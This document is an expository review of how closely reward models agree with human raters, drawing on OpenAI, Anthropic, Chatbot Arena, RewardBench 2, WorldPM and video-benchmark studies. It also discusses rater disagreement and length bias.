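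The result depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose a model is compared with each of three experts on 100 comparisons, with the same result each time. The model is closer to the other two experts on 10 comparisons, the expert is closer on 18, and they tie on 72. The model therefore does at least as well as the expert on 82 comparisons, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90. With ε at 0.2 the model passes, even though each expert did better. With ε at 0.1 it fails. In the paper's experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. Passing means that a model is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person.

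Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare conversations with two chatbots, which makes it the dataset closest to a reward model's task. The failure is weak evidence because each item had only about two raters, so setting one aside usually left only one.

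The test also assumes that the same people rate every item. This is rare in preference data, where many people each contribute a few comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement across the panel changes, on a scale similar to kappa. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, that disagreement rises by 10% or more. For example, if human agreement is 0.28, the test must rule out agreement of about 0.21 or lower in the mixed panels.

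Across 20 datasets and 18 models, Omar and colleagues found that models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 (60% raw agreement for two balanced choices), because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. This seriously limits the test's use here, since agreement was below 0.2 on most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

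### Predicting raters without judging better

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. A model can therefore score higher than a single rater just by making no idiosyncratic choices. The comparison also favors the model because it has learned to predict other people's choices, while the rater only reports her own. She might score higher if she instead guessed what most people would choose.

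Suppose 70% of raters prefer a clearly written medical answer because they miss a wrong dose in it. The best possible model also scores that answer higher, so it agrees with a random rater 70% of the time. A pharmacist who notices the dose and chooses the other answer agrees with a random rater only 30% of the time. Any of these measures would rank her as the worst judge in the group, even though a patient should follow her advice.

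Resnick and colleagues give a numerical example of the problem. If human labels are correct 90% of the time, a perfect classifier agrees with 90% of them. A classifier that is correct only 80% of the time can get the same score by repeating every human mistake and adding as many of its own. Adding raters doesn't solve this if they tend to make the same mistakes. Where evaluators can get the facts, such as the result of a biopsy or a fraud investigation, Resnick and colleagues recommend using them instead of human labels, even if only for a small sample.

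## Reward models measured against raters, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published four papers that report how often raters comparing outputs agreed with each other. Three also report how often a reward model agreed with the raters. In the most detailed paper, the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did, and probably less well than a small panel of raters.

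### Hired raters and researchers in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks such as continuing a story cheerfully and summarizing Reddit posts. Their raters, hired through Scale AI, picked the best of four outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with two outputs.

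To measure agreement, the researchers sent 5% of the questions to five raters each. Two of the researchers then answered a sample of 100 of these questions themselves.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries | Rough equivalent with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 | 59% and 64% |
| An author and a rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 | 63% and 59% |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 | 75% and 74% |

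The last column gives the agreement rate that would produce the same Cohen's kappa if chance agreement were 50% instead of 25%. It is only a rough guide, because choosing among four outputs is a different task from choosing between two.

In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, but in the appendix they give the same figures as the agreement between raters. The table follows the appendix, which lists all the figures together and is more likely to be right. On either reading, the authors agreed with each other far more than with the hired raters.

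In the appendix's version, raters agreed with each other on summaries somewhat more than they agreed with Ziegler and colleagues. The samples are small enough that this could be chance, but the raters seem to have shared a standard that the researchers didn't. Raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, even though the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the original. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters used it as a quick test of accuracy. They concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality the model was meant to learn. The researchers had missed the problem partly because labels went into training as fast as raters produced them, which made quality control difficult.

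### One rater, a panel and a model

An overlapping team at OpenAI tried to fix this the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons in large batches so they could check quality between rounds. They wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, compared some summaries themselves to see which raters agreed with them, and dismissed the weakest raters. They ended up with about 65,000 comparisons, most judged by one rater, and trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

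They then measured agreement among raters, researchers and reward models on four sets of pairs. Both summaries in a pair came from the same policy, so no judge could do well just by recognizing the better policy. A panel's choice is the most common choice among at least three raters, excluding the rater whose choice it is meant to predict.

| Source of the summaries | Rater and rater | Rater and panel | Rater and 6.7B model | Rater and 1.3B model | The two models |
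|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B policy trained on human-written summaries | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 78.8% ± 1.8 |
| Reddit, 6.7B policy trained on human-written summaries | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 78.8% ± 1.0 |
| Reddit, 6.7B policy trained on reward-model scores | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | 71.4% ± 2.0 |
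| News articles | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 64.8% ± 1.4 | 76.6% ± 1.2 |

The ± figures are standard errors, so the true value should be within about two standard errors of the reported one. In the first row, the larger model leads a single rater by 2.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5, so the two are indistinguishable. The same is true in the other three rows.

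The panel predicts a rater better than the larger model does in every row. None of the four gaps is convincing alone, but their weighted average is about 4 points, with a standard error of about 2 if the errors are independent. On the rater equivalence measure that Resnick and colleagues proposed, the model is worth between one and three raters.

The researchers' own choices, available only for the first set, show the same pattern. They matched a single rater's choice 77.7% of the time (± 2.1), the larger model's 78.0% (± 3.9) and the panel's 84.4% (± 3.3). The difference between the panel and the model is 6.4 points, with a standard error of about 5. In the training data, the most common choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater. Stiennon and colleagues still usually asked only one rater per pair, to collect as many comparisons as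 possible.

The model did about as well as a single rater, but it probably had room to improve. When two raters agree 68.6% of the time, the best possible model could be anywhere from 68.6% to about 80% accurate, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair split raters about 80 to 20, a majority of three raters would match a fourth 74.4% of the time, which is what Stiennon and colleagues measured. The standard error is also consistent with a less even spread, but the limit was probably several points above the model's 70.8%, and perhaps nearly ten. Accuracy was also still rising with scale, by about 1.1 points when the number of comparisons doubled and about 1.8 when the model's size doubled.

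Stiennon and colleagues report that on summaries from this policy, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (± 4), less than the 77.7% of the time they agreed with raters. Raters agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. If all these figures came from the same pairs and everyone chose independently, this would be nearly impossible, because researchers could match such noisy raters 77.7% of the time only if they agreed with each other at least 91% of the time. Probably the pairs that researchers labeled were easier, or the raters on those pairs were better. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, so a difference between two of these figures can reflect the pairs as much as the judges.

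The researchers are not fully independent judges of the model either, because they instructed and corrected the raters it learned from and decided which ones to keep. The model's 78% agreement with the researchers therefore shows that they successfully passed on their standard, which Ziegler's team had failed to do.

### News articles, edited summaries and optimized summaries

The news articles tested whether the reward models had learned anything beyond Reddit, since they had trained only on Reddit posts. The larger model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9%. This is less impressive than it looks. The standard error on the raters' figure is 4.3 points, so their true agreement could be anything from about 58% to 75%. Simply choosing the longer summary would also have matched raters 62.4% of the time on news, compared with 54.4% in the first Reddit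 set. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's accuracy on news. The appendix has 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length, so the main text may have the wrong number.)

An independent replication by Gleave and Irving (2022), *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, supports the basic result. They trained reward models on the comparisons OpenAI had released, starting from small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher. Their largest model, with about 1.3 billion parameters, matched raters' choices 64.8% of the time on Reddit and 65.9% on news. These figures are close to those for OpenAI's model of the same size, although the test pairs were not identical. The smaller models were less accurate on Reddit, at 61.8% with 417 million parameters and 60.7% with 117 million.

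Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on pairs where one summary was better by design. They asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then had other raters compare the versions without knowing which was edited. The larger model scored the edited version higher 83–84% of the time, and the raters preferred it 84–86% of the time (the main text and appendix give slightly different figures). The model trailed the raters by more when the edit shortened the summary. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. A count of shared words would mostly miss that change, so the model was responding to meaning.

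The hardest pairs came from the policy that OpenAI had trained to raise the reward model's score. On these pairs, the larger model's accuracy fell to 62.3%, from around 70% on the other Reddit summaries. Raters agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time, which suggests that the summaries had become harder for anyone to tell apart. But that figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the true agreement could be as low as 49% or as high as 72%. If it is near the top of that range, the model did worse than people on outputs it had helped to produce. The data can't settle this, but in a separate experiment with an earlier reward model, optimizing hard enough against its score made summaries worse.

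The accuracy of ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, had fallen to chance on these pairs (49.9%). A reward model with 62% accuracy was still much better than the tools available in 2020.

### Agreement between reward models

In the first set of Reddit pairs, the two reward models agreed with each other 78.8% of the time, more than either agreed with raters. The other sets show the same pattern. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models make the same mistakes. Individual raters are noisy, so two models that both predicted the majority perfectly would always agree with each other but would agree with a single rater much less often.

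A rough way to allow for this noise is to assume that every pair splits raters 80 to 20. To match a single rater 70.8% of the time, the larger model must then choose the majority's preferred summary in about 85% of pairs. The smaller model, at 65.8%, must do so in about 76%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two models would agree on about 68% of pairs (roughly 65% where both choose the majority's preference and 4% where neither does; the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). They actually agreed on almost 79%, so under this assumption they must often have gone against the majority on the same pairs.

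This is unsurprising, because Stiennon and colleagues trained both models on the same comparisons, starting from language models of the same family. A panel of people has an advantage because individual mistakes cancel out, so adding a second reward model that tends to make the same mistakes as the first helps much less than adding a second person.

Gleave and Irving found a related problem when they tested whether disagreement between reward models could warn of error. They trained groups of reward models from one language model, giving each a different random final layer and a different sample of the data. In place of human raters, they used another reward model trained on all the data, so that they knew the right answers exactly. Across pairs, the correlation between a group's disagreement and its error was 0.36 at best, even with 42 models in the group, so disagreement explained only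 about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that models trained from the same starting point are too similar for their disagreement to reveal their mistakes, and suggest starting from several different language models.

### Raters left out of training

The raters in the summarization tests came from the same team that produced the training data, so a reward model might have done well by learning the habits of those particular people. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this when they built InstructGPT, which had to handle a much wider range of requests than summarization. They divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held out once. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

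The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy (95% confidence interval ± 0.4) and those of held-out raters with 69.6% (± 0.9). The 2.8-point drop is real but small. With held-out raters, the models kept seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing (50%), so most of what they had learned was common across raters.

However, all the raters belonged to one team, had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. The experiment shows that a reward model can predict the choices of a new member of that team, but not how well it would predict the choices of someone hired elsewhere or of the customers who wrote the prompts.

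Ouyang and colleagues also report that the training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5). This figure can be compared with the reward model's accuracy only if the model and the raters judged the same pairs. In that case, the model predicts familiar raters as well as they predict each other, and new raters three points worse. But the pairs may differ, because the accuracy figures come from the raters' rankings, which contain pairs of varying difficulty, while the agreement figure can come only from pairs that at least two raters judged.

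Suppose, for example, that raters split 90 to 10 on easy pairs and 60 to 40 on hard ones. Two raters then agree on 82% of easy pairs and 52% of hard ones, and no judge can be more than 90% accurate on easy pairs or 60% on hard ones. If two-thirds of the pairs used to measure agreement are easy, raters agree 72% of the time. If only one-third of the pairs used to test the model are easy, a model that reaches both limits is 70% accurate and appears two points worse than a human rater.

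The paper's other agreement figure, 77.3% (± 1.3), is even less comparable because it describes different people. OpenAI hired them separately through the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their choices as training data. Ouyang and colleagues call them held-out labelers, but they are distinct from the held-out groups in the five-way split. These labelers helped evaluate the finished policies and preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training raters did. That is evidence that the policy appealed to new people, but it does not measure how accurately the reward model predicts their choices.

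The unscreened raters agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, most likely because they had easier pairs to compare. Evaluation compared outputs from models of very different quality, and the largest InstructGPT beat the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of similar policies, which are harder to tell apart.

### Crowdworkers chosen for their writing

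Anthropic was less strict with its raters. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and chose whom to keep by reading their conversations with the model. The researchers expected people who wrote well and asked interesting questions to have good judgment. They did not check whether these workers agreed with them until afterwards, and average agreement was only about 63%.

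This is well below the 77% agreement between OpenAI's researchers and their raters on summaries. Open-ended conversations leave more room for disagreement than short summaries do, and OpenAI had trained its raters to agree with its researchers, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's crowdworkers had worse judgment. Anthropic bet that a variety of conversations and opinions would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

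Bai and colleagues compared crowdworkers, researchers and reward models on about 320 test comparisons. The models agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices they had been trained on, but the largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did. Richie and colleagues found something similar in their simulations. The evidence from Bai and colleagues is weak, however, because an agreement rate near 63% on 320 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is more than enough to account for a slight lead. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

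The reward model's lead over humans was larger on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which Anthropic researchers had chosen pairs of responses. The model preferred the intended response in 86% of pairs, while another research team had reported an average human score of 75%. The Anthropic researchers decided which response was better, so the score again measures agreement with them. The model was confidently wrong about three pairs, and in each it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

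## Reward models measured against raters since 2024

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested reward models on votes from the public and on questions that have a right answer. The best reward models agree with public voters in two-thirds to three-quarters of everyday comparisons. In 2020, OpenAI's best model matched about 71% of its raters' choices between summaries. Reward models may have improved despite the similar figures, because the newer tests cover far more kinds of requests. It is unclear how much larger models and more data have helped.

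### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that uses 16,038 of these comparisons. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy to raise a reward model's score.) About 6,100 people cast the votes, in more than 120 languages, on answers from 20 leading chatbots. Nobody hired or instructed the voters. The chatbots had already gone through RLHF, which Frick and colleagues expected to make their answers harder to tell apart.

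A separate part of the test, based on exam questions, gives a reward model one correct and one incorrect answer from the same chatbot. The table compares some of the results.

| Judge | Matches the human vote | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 67.3% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B (reward model) | 64.6% | 62% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% |
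| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (reward model) | 59.1% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 56.6% | 56% |

Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate reward model at predicting human votes. A group of LLM judges voting together did slightly better, at 68.6%, without any training on these comparisons. Five of the 13 reward models did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer. With this many votes, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so most of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

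The remaining room for improvement is hard to estimate because each comparison has only one vote, from the person who wrote the request, so nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement from these data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters agreed with each other, or with researchers, about 63% to 77% of the time on various tasks. If Arena voters would agree 63% of the time, the best possible model would be between 63% and 75% accurate, and the limit would be higher if they agreed more often. The LLM judges' 68.6% accuracy rules out the bottom of this range, because a judge can exceed the limit only by chance.

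Frick and colleagues also used each judge's choices to rank the 20 chatbots, and compared the result with the ranking from the human votes. Always picking the longer answer matched 59.8% of votes but produced a poor ranking, with a correlation of 0.34. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of votes, but its ranking was almost the same as the voters', with a correlation of 0.95. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors that favor no particular chatbot cancel out. The length rule's errors don't cancel out because they consistently favor long-winded chatbots. A judge with low pairwise accuracy can therefore be useful for deciding which of two chatbots is better overall, but of little use for deciding which of two answers to send to a user.

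### Questions with a right answer

For the exam questions, Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers to each question from a single chatbot and checked them automatically, for example by running the code or comparing the final answer with the official one. Disagreement between raters cannot limit accuracy here, so a perfect judge would score close to 100%. (It might miss a few, because a chatbot sometimes guesses the right option after faulty reasoning. The researchers dropped most questions that the chatbot answered correctly less than 10% of the time, partly for this reason.)

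Athene-RM-70B averaged 69%, with 79% on competition mathematics and 59% on graduate-level science questions. The science score is barely better than guessing, on questions where correctness matters most to a reader who can't check the answer. Rater disagreement alone is also unlikely to explain the model's similar 66.6% on human votes, because a model that often fails to identify the correct answer will also miss some votes that people cast because one answer was wrong.

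Identifying correct answers and predicting human votes are still distinct abilities. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was the second-best reward model on correctness, but it predicted human votes slightly less well than a rule that always picks the longer answer. That rule agreed with voters 60% of the time and with the answer key 46% of the time. A developer who wants correct answers and one who wants popular answers might choose different reward models.

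In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested only whether reward models pick answers that are better by a fixed standard, because they considered preference labels too subjective to use as a target. They wrote the benchmark to replace the original RewardBench, on which the leading models had little room to improve. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

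| Category | What the good answer does | Best reward model | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 78.5% | 65.7% |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 37.2% | 55.3% |
| Math | Reaches the right result | 69.9% | 81.1% |
| Safety | Refuses a request it should refuse | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Focus | Answers the question asked | 95.4% | 86.7% |
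| Ties | Is one of several equally good answers | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 77.2% |

The columns show QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reward model and the LLM judge with the highest averages when the benchmark came out. The "Ties" category tests the size of the score gaps as well as their direction. For example, a chatbot asked to name a color of the rainbow could correctly say red or green. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right ones. Most tests of pairwise accuracy would not detect a strong, arbitrary preference for red.

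Scores on *RewardBench 2* were about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. Some of the drop comes from having models pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A model that picks correctly between two answers 96% of the time would pick the best of four about 88% of the time if its errors were independent, so the new format could explain up to about 8 of the 20 points for such a model. The rest presumably comes from harder material and from developers tuning their models to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspected such tuning because scores on the two versions were less correlated for other developers' models than for the team's own.

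These labels also have weaknesses. For factuality, Malik and colleagues asked two language models whether each answer was accurate and kept it only if they agreed. A reward model would lose points for spotting an error that both language models missed. The instruction-following labels are more reliable because a program can check, for example, whether an answer contains the letter "u". The best reward model was right on these only 37% of the time.

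High scores on such tests are weak evidence of agreement with the public. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came sixth on *RewardBench 2*, with 75.8%, but last among the 13 reward models on Arena votes.

### A reward model trained on five million comparisons

The company that runs Chatbot Arena has built a reward model that appears to match the site's voters much more closely than the public alternatives do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *DualEval* as a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on more than five million human comparisons. Eighteen chatbots answered 1,300 requests from the site, and the researchers used the reward model in place of voters to score every answer. This makes nearly 200,000 pairwise comparisons possible.

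Li and colleagues checked the scores against human votes on a small set of older comparisons. They also tested a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on the same pairs.

| Type of request | Pairs | Company's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

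The samples are small, so each figure has a standard error of two to four points. The company's model is clearly ahead on coding, math and everyday requests, but its lead on other expert questions could be chance. Li and colleagues removed ties, as Frick and colleagues had done, which raises accuracy because voters are more likely to declare a tie when two answers are close. If a fifth of all votes were ties, a model with 74% accuracy on the rest would have picked the voter's preferred answer in only 59% of all pairs.

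Li and colleagues give no inter-rater agreement for these pairs, but the better model's accuracy sets a minimum for it. For a model to match voters 87.5% of the time, an average of at least 87.5% of people must favor the more popular answer. Two voters would then agree at least 78% of the time. The same calculation gives at least about 61% for coding and 62% for everyday requests. Voter disagreement alone therefore cannot explain the public model's 57.3% on coding, since another model reached 73.9% on the same pairs.

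The comparison doesn't show why the company's model did better. It is four times larger, and it was probably trained on votes from the same website, so its scores may reflect what Arena visitors like rather than what people in general like. The votes used in the comparison were held out from training, but Li and colleagues don't say whether the training data included other votes by the same people. OpenAI's experiment with InstructGPT suggests that testing on new raters makes only a small difference when they belong to the same team, but the difference could be larger between a website's visitors and everyone else.

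The gap between the two models greatly affected their rankings of the 18 chatbots. Rankings based on the company's scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.87 with Arena's public leaderboards for coding, math and expert questions. Those based on the public model's scores correlated at only 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for math and 0.25 for expert questions. The last figure is surprising because the public model was only six points less accurate on expert questions. Its errors probably favored some chatbots over others, as the length rule's errors did in Frick and colleagues' test.

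### What more data and larger models add

In OpenAI's 2020 tests, each doubling of the number of comparisons added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and each doubling of model size added about 1.8. If those gains had continued, a model with 72 billion parameters and 15 million comparisons would have matched raters about 86% of the time. Disagreement among raters would have limited accuracy to about 80%, so the gains had to shrink eventually.

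*WorldPM*, which used votes on Stack Exchange answers as comparisons, tested how far such gains extend. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on other people's test sets, which they sorted into three kinds.

Loss on answers with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written reply to the wrong question, fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions that have a correct answer, only the largest model improved on all six test sets. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including graduate-level science, and the smallest didn't improve on any.

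More data didn't help models of any size on subjective preferences, and the loss sometimes rose. Wang and colleagues tried preferences from Arena votes, trained raters in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter model did better than the smallest one, but the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, one model was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first. If Arena voters and GPT-4 favor long answers more than Stack Exchange users do, a model that stops favoring length will score lower on their comparisons even as it improves in other ways.

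To test this, Wang and colleagues added length and formatting to the score as separate factors, with weights fitted to each test set. This adjustment helped more as the models grew and trained for longer, as expected if the explanation is right, and it put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on two of the three sources. But even with the adjustment, more training data didn't improve the results. The results on the trained raters' comparisons fit the explanation especially poorly, because the adjustment barely changed them and more data didn't improve them either. The researchers don't resolve this, but they suspect that forum users and the people behind the tests also disagree about things other than style.

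Over-confidence is another possible cause, but it probably does not fully explain the lack of improvement, which remained after the style analysis rescaled the scores to fit each test set. That rescaling should have removed most of the effect of over-confidence. To see the effect, suppose 70% of people prefer one answer. A model whose scores imply 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on that pair. A model whose scores imply 95% has a loss of 0.93, although it also scores the more popular answer higher. Assigning 50% to every pair would give a lower loss, 0.69. A model that learned from clear-cut forum votes could therefore have a rising loss on noisier votes without becoming less accurate.

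The same models became more accurate on Arena votes when Wang and colleagues trained them further on ordinary preference datasets, so disagreement among voters doesn't explain the lack of improvement either, at least on those votes. The table gives the models' accuracy on the Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected.

| Preference dataset | 7B model | 7B, forum votes first | 72B model | 72B, forum votes first |
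|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The highest figure, 68.9%, is about two points above Athene-RM-70B's in 2024. The real gain may be smaller, because these figures include the style adjustment, whose weights Wang and colleagues fitted to the test votes. On the benchmark's exam questions, the best model averaged about 75%, compared with 69% for Athene-RM-70B. Reward models had therefore improved more at recognizing correct answers than at predicting Arena visitors' choices.

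Without the forum data, increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters added between 1.4 and 2 points. That is roughly half a point per doubling, less than a third of the gain OpenAI measured in 2020. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested its models on the same kind of summaries and raters they were trained on, while Wang and colleagues tested theirs on votes from new raters on unfamiliar requests.

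The type of data mattered more than its quantity in some cases. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on Stack Exchange matched 62.8% of Arena votes, the one trained on Quora 60.2%, and the one trained on Reddit 55.1%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board did as well as the one trained on the whole site, at 62.9%. Apparently, much of what Arena voters prefer can be learned from discussions of mathematics. The rest may require comparisons from the voters themselves, which would fit the strong results of Arena's own model.

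### Videos on which people agree

Most of these tests leave open whether a reward model disagreed with a voter because the model was wrong or because the voter was unusual. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, avoided this problem by pairing AI-generated videos with copies they had made worse in one way, for example by cutting the video into six segments and shuffling them. They made 1,000 pairs for each of eight such changes and tested nine video reward models.

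They also showed people 45 pairs of each kind to check that the flaw was visible. For each change, the table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the intended video and the highest score of any reward model.

| Change that makes the video worse | People | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in the wrong order | 100% | 60.8% |
| Frames held so that motion stutters | 93% | 71.6% |
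| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 100% | 84.7% |
| One detail of the request changed | 98% | 78.9% |
| Fewer steps of refinement by the generator | 84% | 80.5% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 98% | 76.3% |
| Weaker generator | 98% | 89.6% |
| Weakest generator | 100% | 81.6% |

People chose the intended answer 96.4% of the time on average, while the best single reward model, VideoReward, averaged 73.3%. Two people choosing independently at that human rate would agree with each other at least about 93% of the time, so rater noise could account for only a small part of the 23-point gap. With 45 pairs per change, the human figures are imprecise, and the reward models' shortfall is within the margin of error for two changes: fewer refinement steps and the weaker generator with no shared first frame.

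The shuffled videos were the hardest for the reward models. Six of the nine did no better than chance, although some of them lost points because Li and colleagues counted a tie as an error. General-purpose models had the same weakness. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was right on 58.9% of the shuffled pairs when prompted as a judge. With more frames from each video, VideoReward improved to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 got worse.

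Ordinary human comparisons had hidden this problem. The usual benchmarks ask people to compare videos from different generators, some of which are much better than others. Li and colleagues could predict 74% to 78% of the human choices on three such benchmarks from the generators' identities alone, which was more accurate than VideoReward on all three. A reward model can thus get a respectable score by detecting the better generator's visual style, without assessing whether events happen in a sensible order. Tests on text can have the same flaw when they compare answers from different chatbots. OpenAI had avoided it in 2020 by pairing summaries from the same policy.

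People also agree much less on ordinary comparisons than on these controlled ones. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had people compare videos from three generators of similar quality, with the same 240 comparisons made in each of three rounds. Between any two rounds, only 59.4% of the choices matched. At that level of agreement, no model could match an individual choice more than about 72% of the time.

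Nearly all the disagreement was between rounds. Within a round, people compared all three videos for each prompt, and their choices formed a cycle only 2% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. A single score per video could therefore have reproduced nearly all the choices in any one round, but not in all three. For these videos, cycles were a much smaller obstacle to scoring than differences between people or changes in the same people's preferences.

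Reward models can be trained to detect when a video's frames are out of order. Li and colleagues trained two small models on 160,000 pairs made with the same eight changes, and these were right on 85% and 90% of shuffled videos made from new prompts. The network was already capable of learning the difference, but little in its earlier training data had required it. Both models averaged over 96% across the eight changes, about the same as people. Because they were trained on exactly those changes, the result doesn't show that they would detect other kinds of flaws.

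## What a single score loses when people want different things

Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. A Bradley-Terry reward model turns this split into a small score gap in A's favor. The raters may have been guessing, or A may suit 55 of them and badly hurt the other 45. The fitted gap is the same in both cases, although the payoffs are very different.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, such as clicking without reading. Some comes from unclear questions. When asked which answer is more "helpful", one rater may look for information and another for emotional support. Raters with no opinion on a subject may make one up on the spot and choose differently a week later. Raters also sometimes disagree because they have different values or needs.

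*DisaBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models harm disabled people, gives an example of people with different needs. Four raters scored how harmful various prompts were, and each gave the highest scores to categories that matched their own experience of disability. When they judged whether a model's response was harmful, their agreement was low, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31. With so few raters, these results are more useful as an example of disagreement than as an estimate of how common it is.

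Counting votes can't show why people disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined social media posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive, each labeled by three people. A 2–1 split might mean that one person draws the line elsewhere or misread the post. The paper hypothesizes that reward models trained on such votes become over-confident about contested cases.

Adding more raters would not show whether people firmly disagree or choose at random. If 55% of people firmly prefer A and 45% firmly prefer B, two people agree 50.5% of the time. Two people also agree 50.5% of the time if everyone picks at random with a 55% chance of choosing A. Developers could tell these cases apart by asking the same people again, but they rarely do. People with firm views would repeat their choice every time, while people picking at random would repeat theirs only 50.5% of the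 time.

### Asking one question at a time

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safe RLHF* how much the wording of the question put to raters matters. They had crowdworkers compare answers to the same prompts, some of which asked for dangerous help. For a prompt like how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Two raters might agree on both points but disagree about which answer is better overall, because one gives safety more weight.

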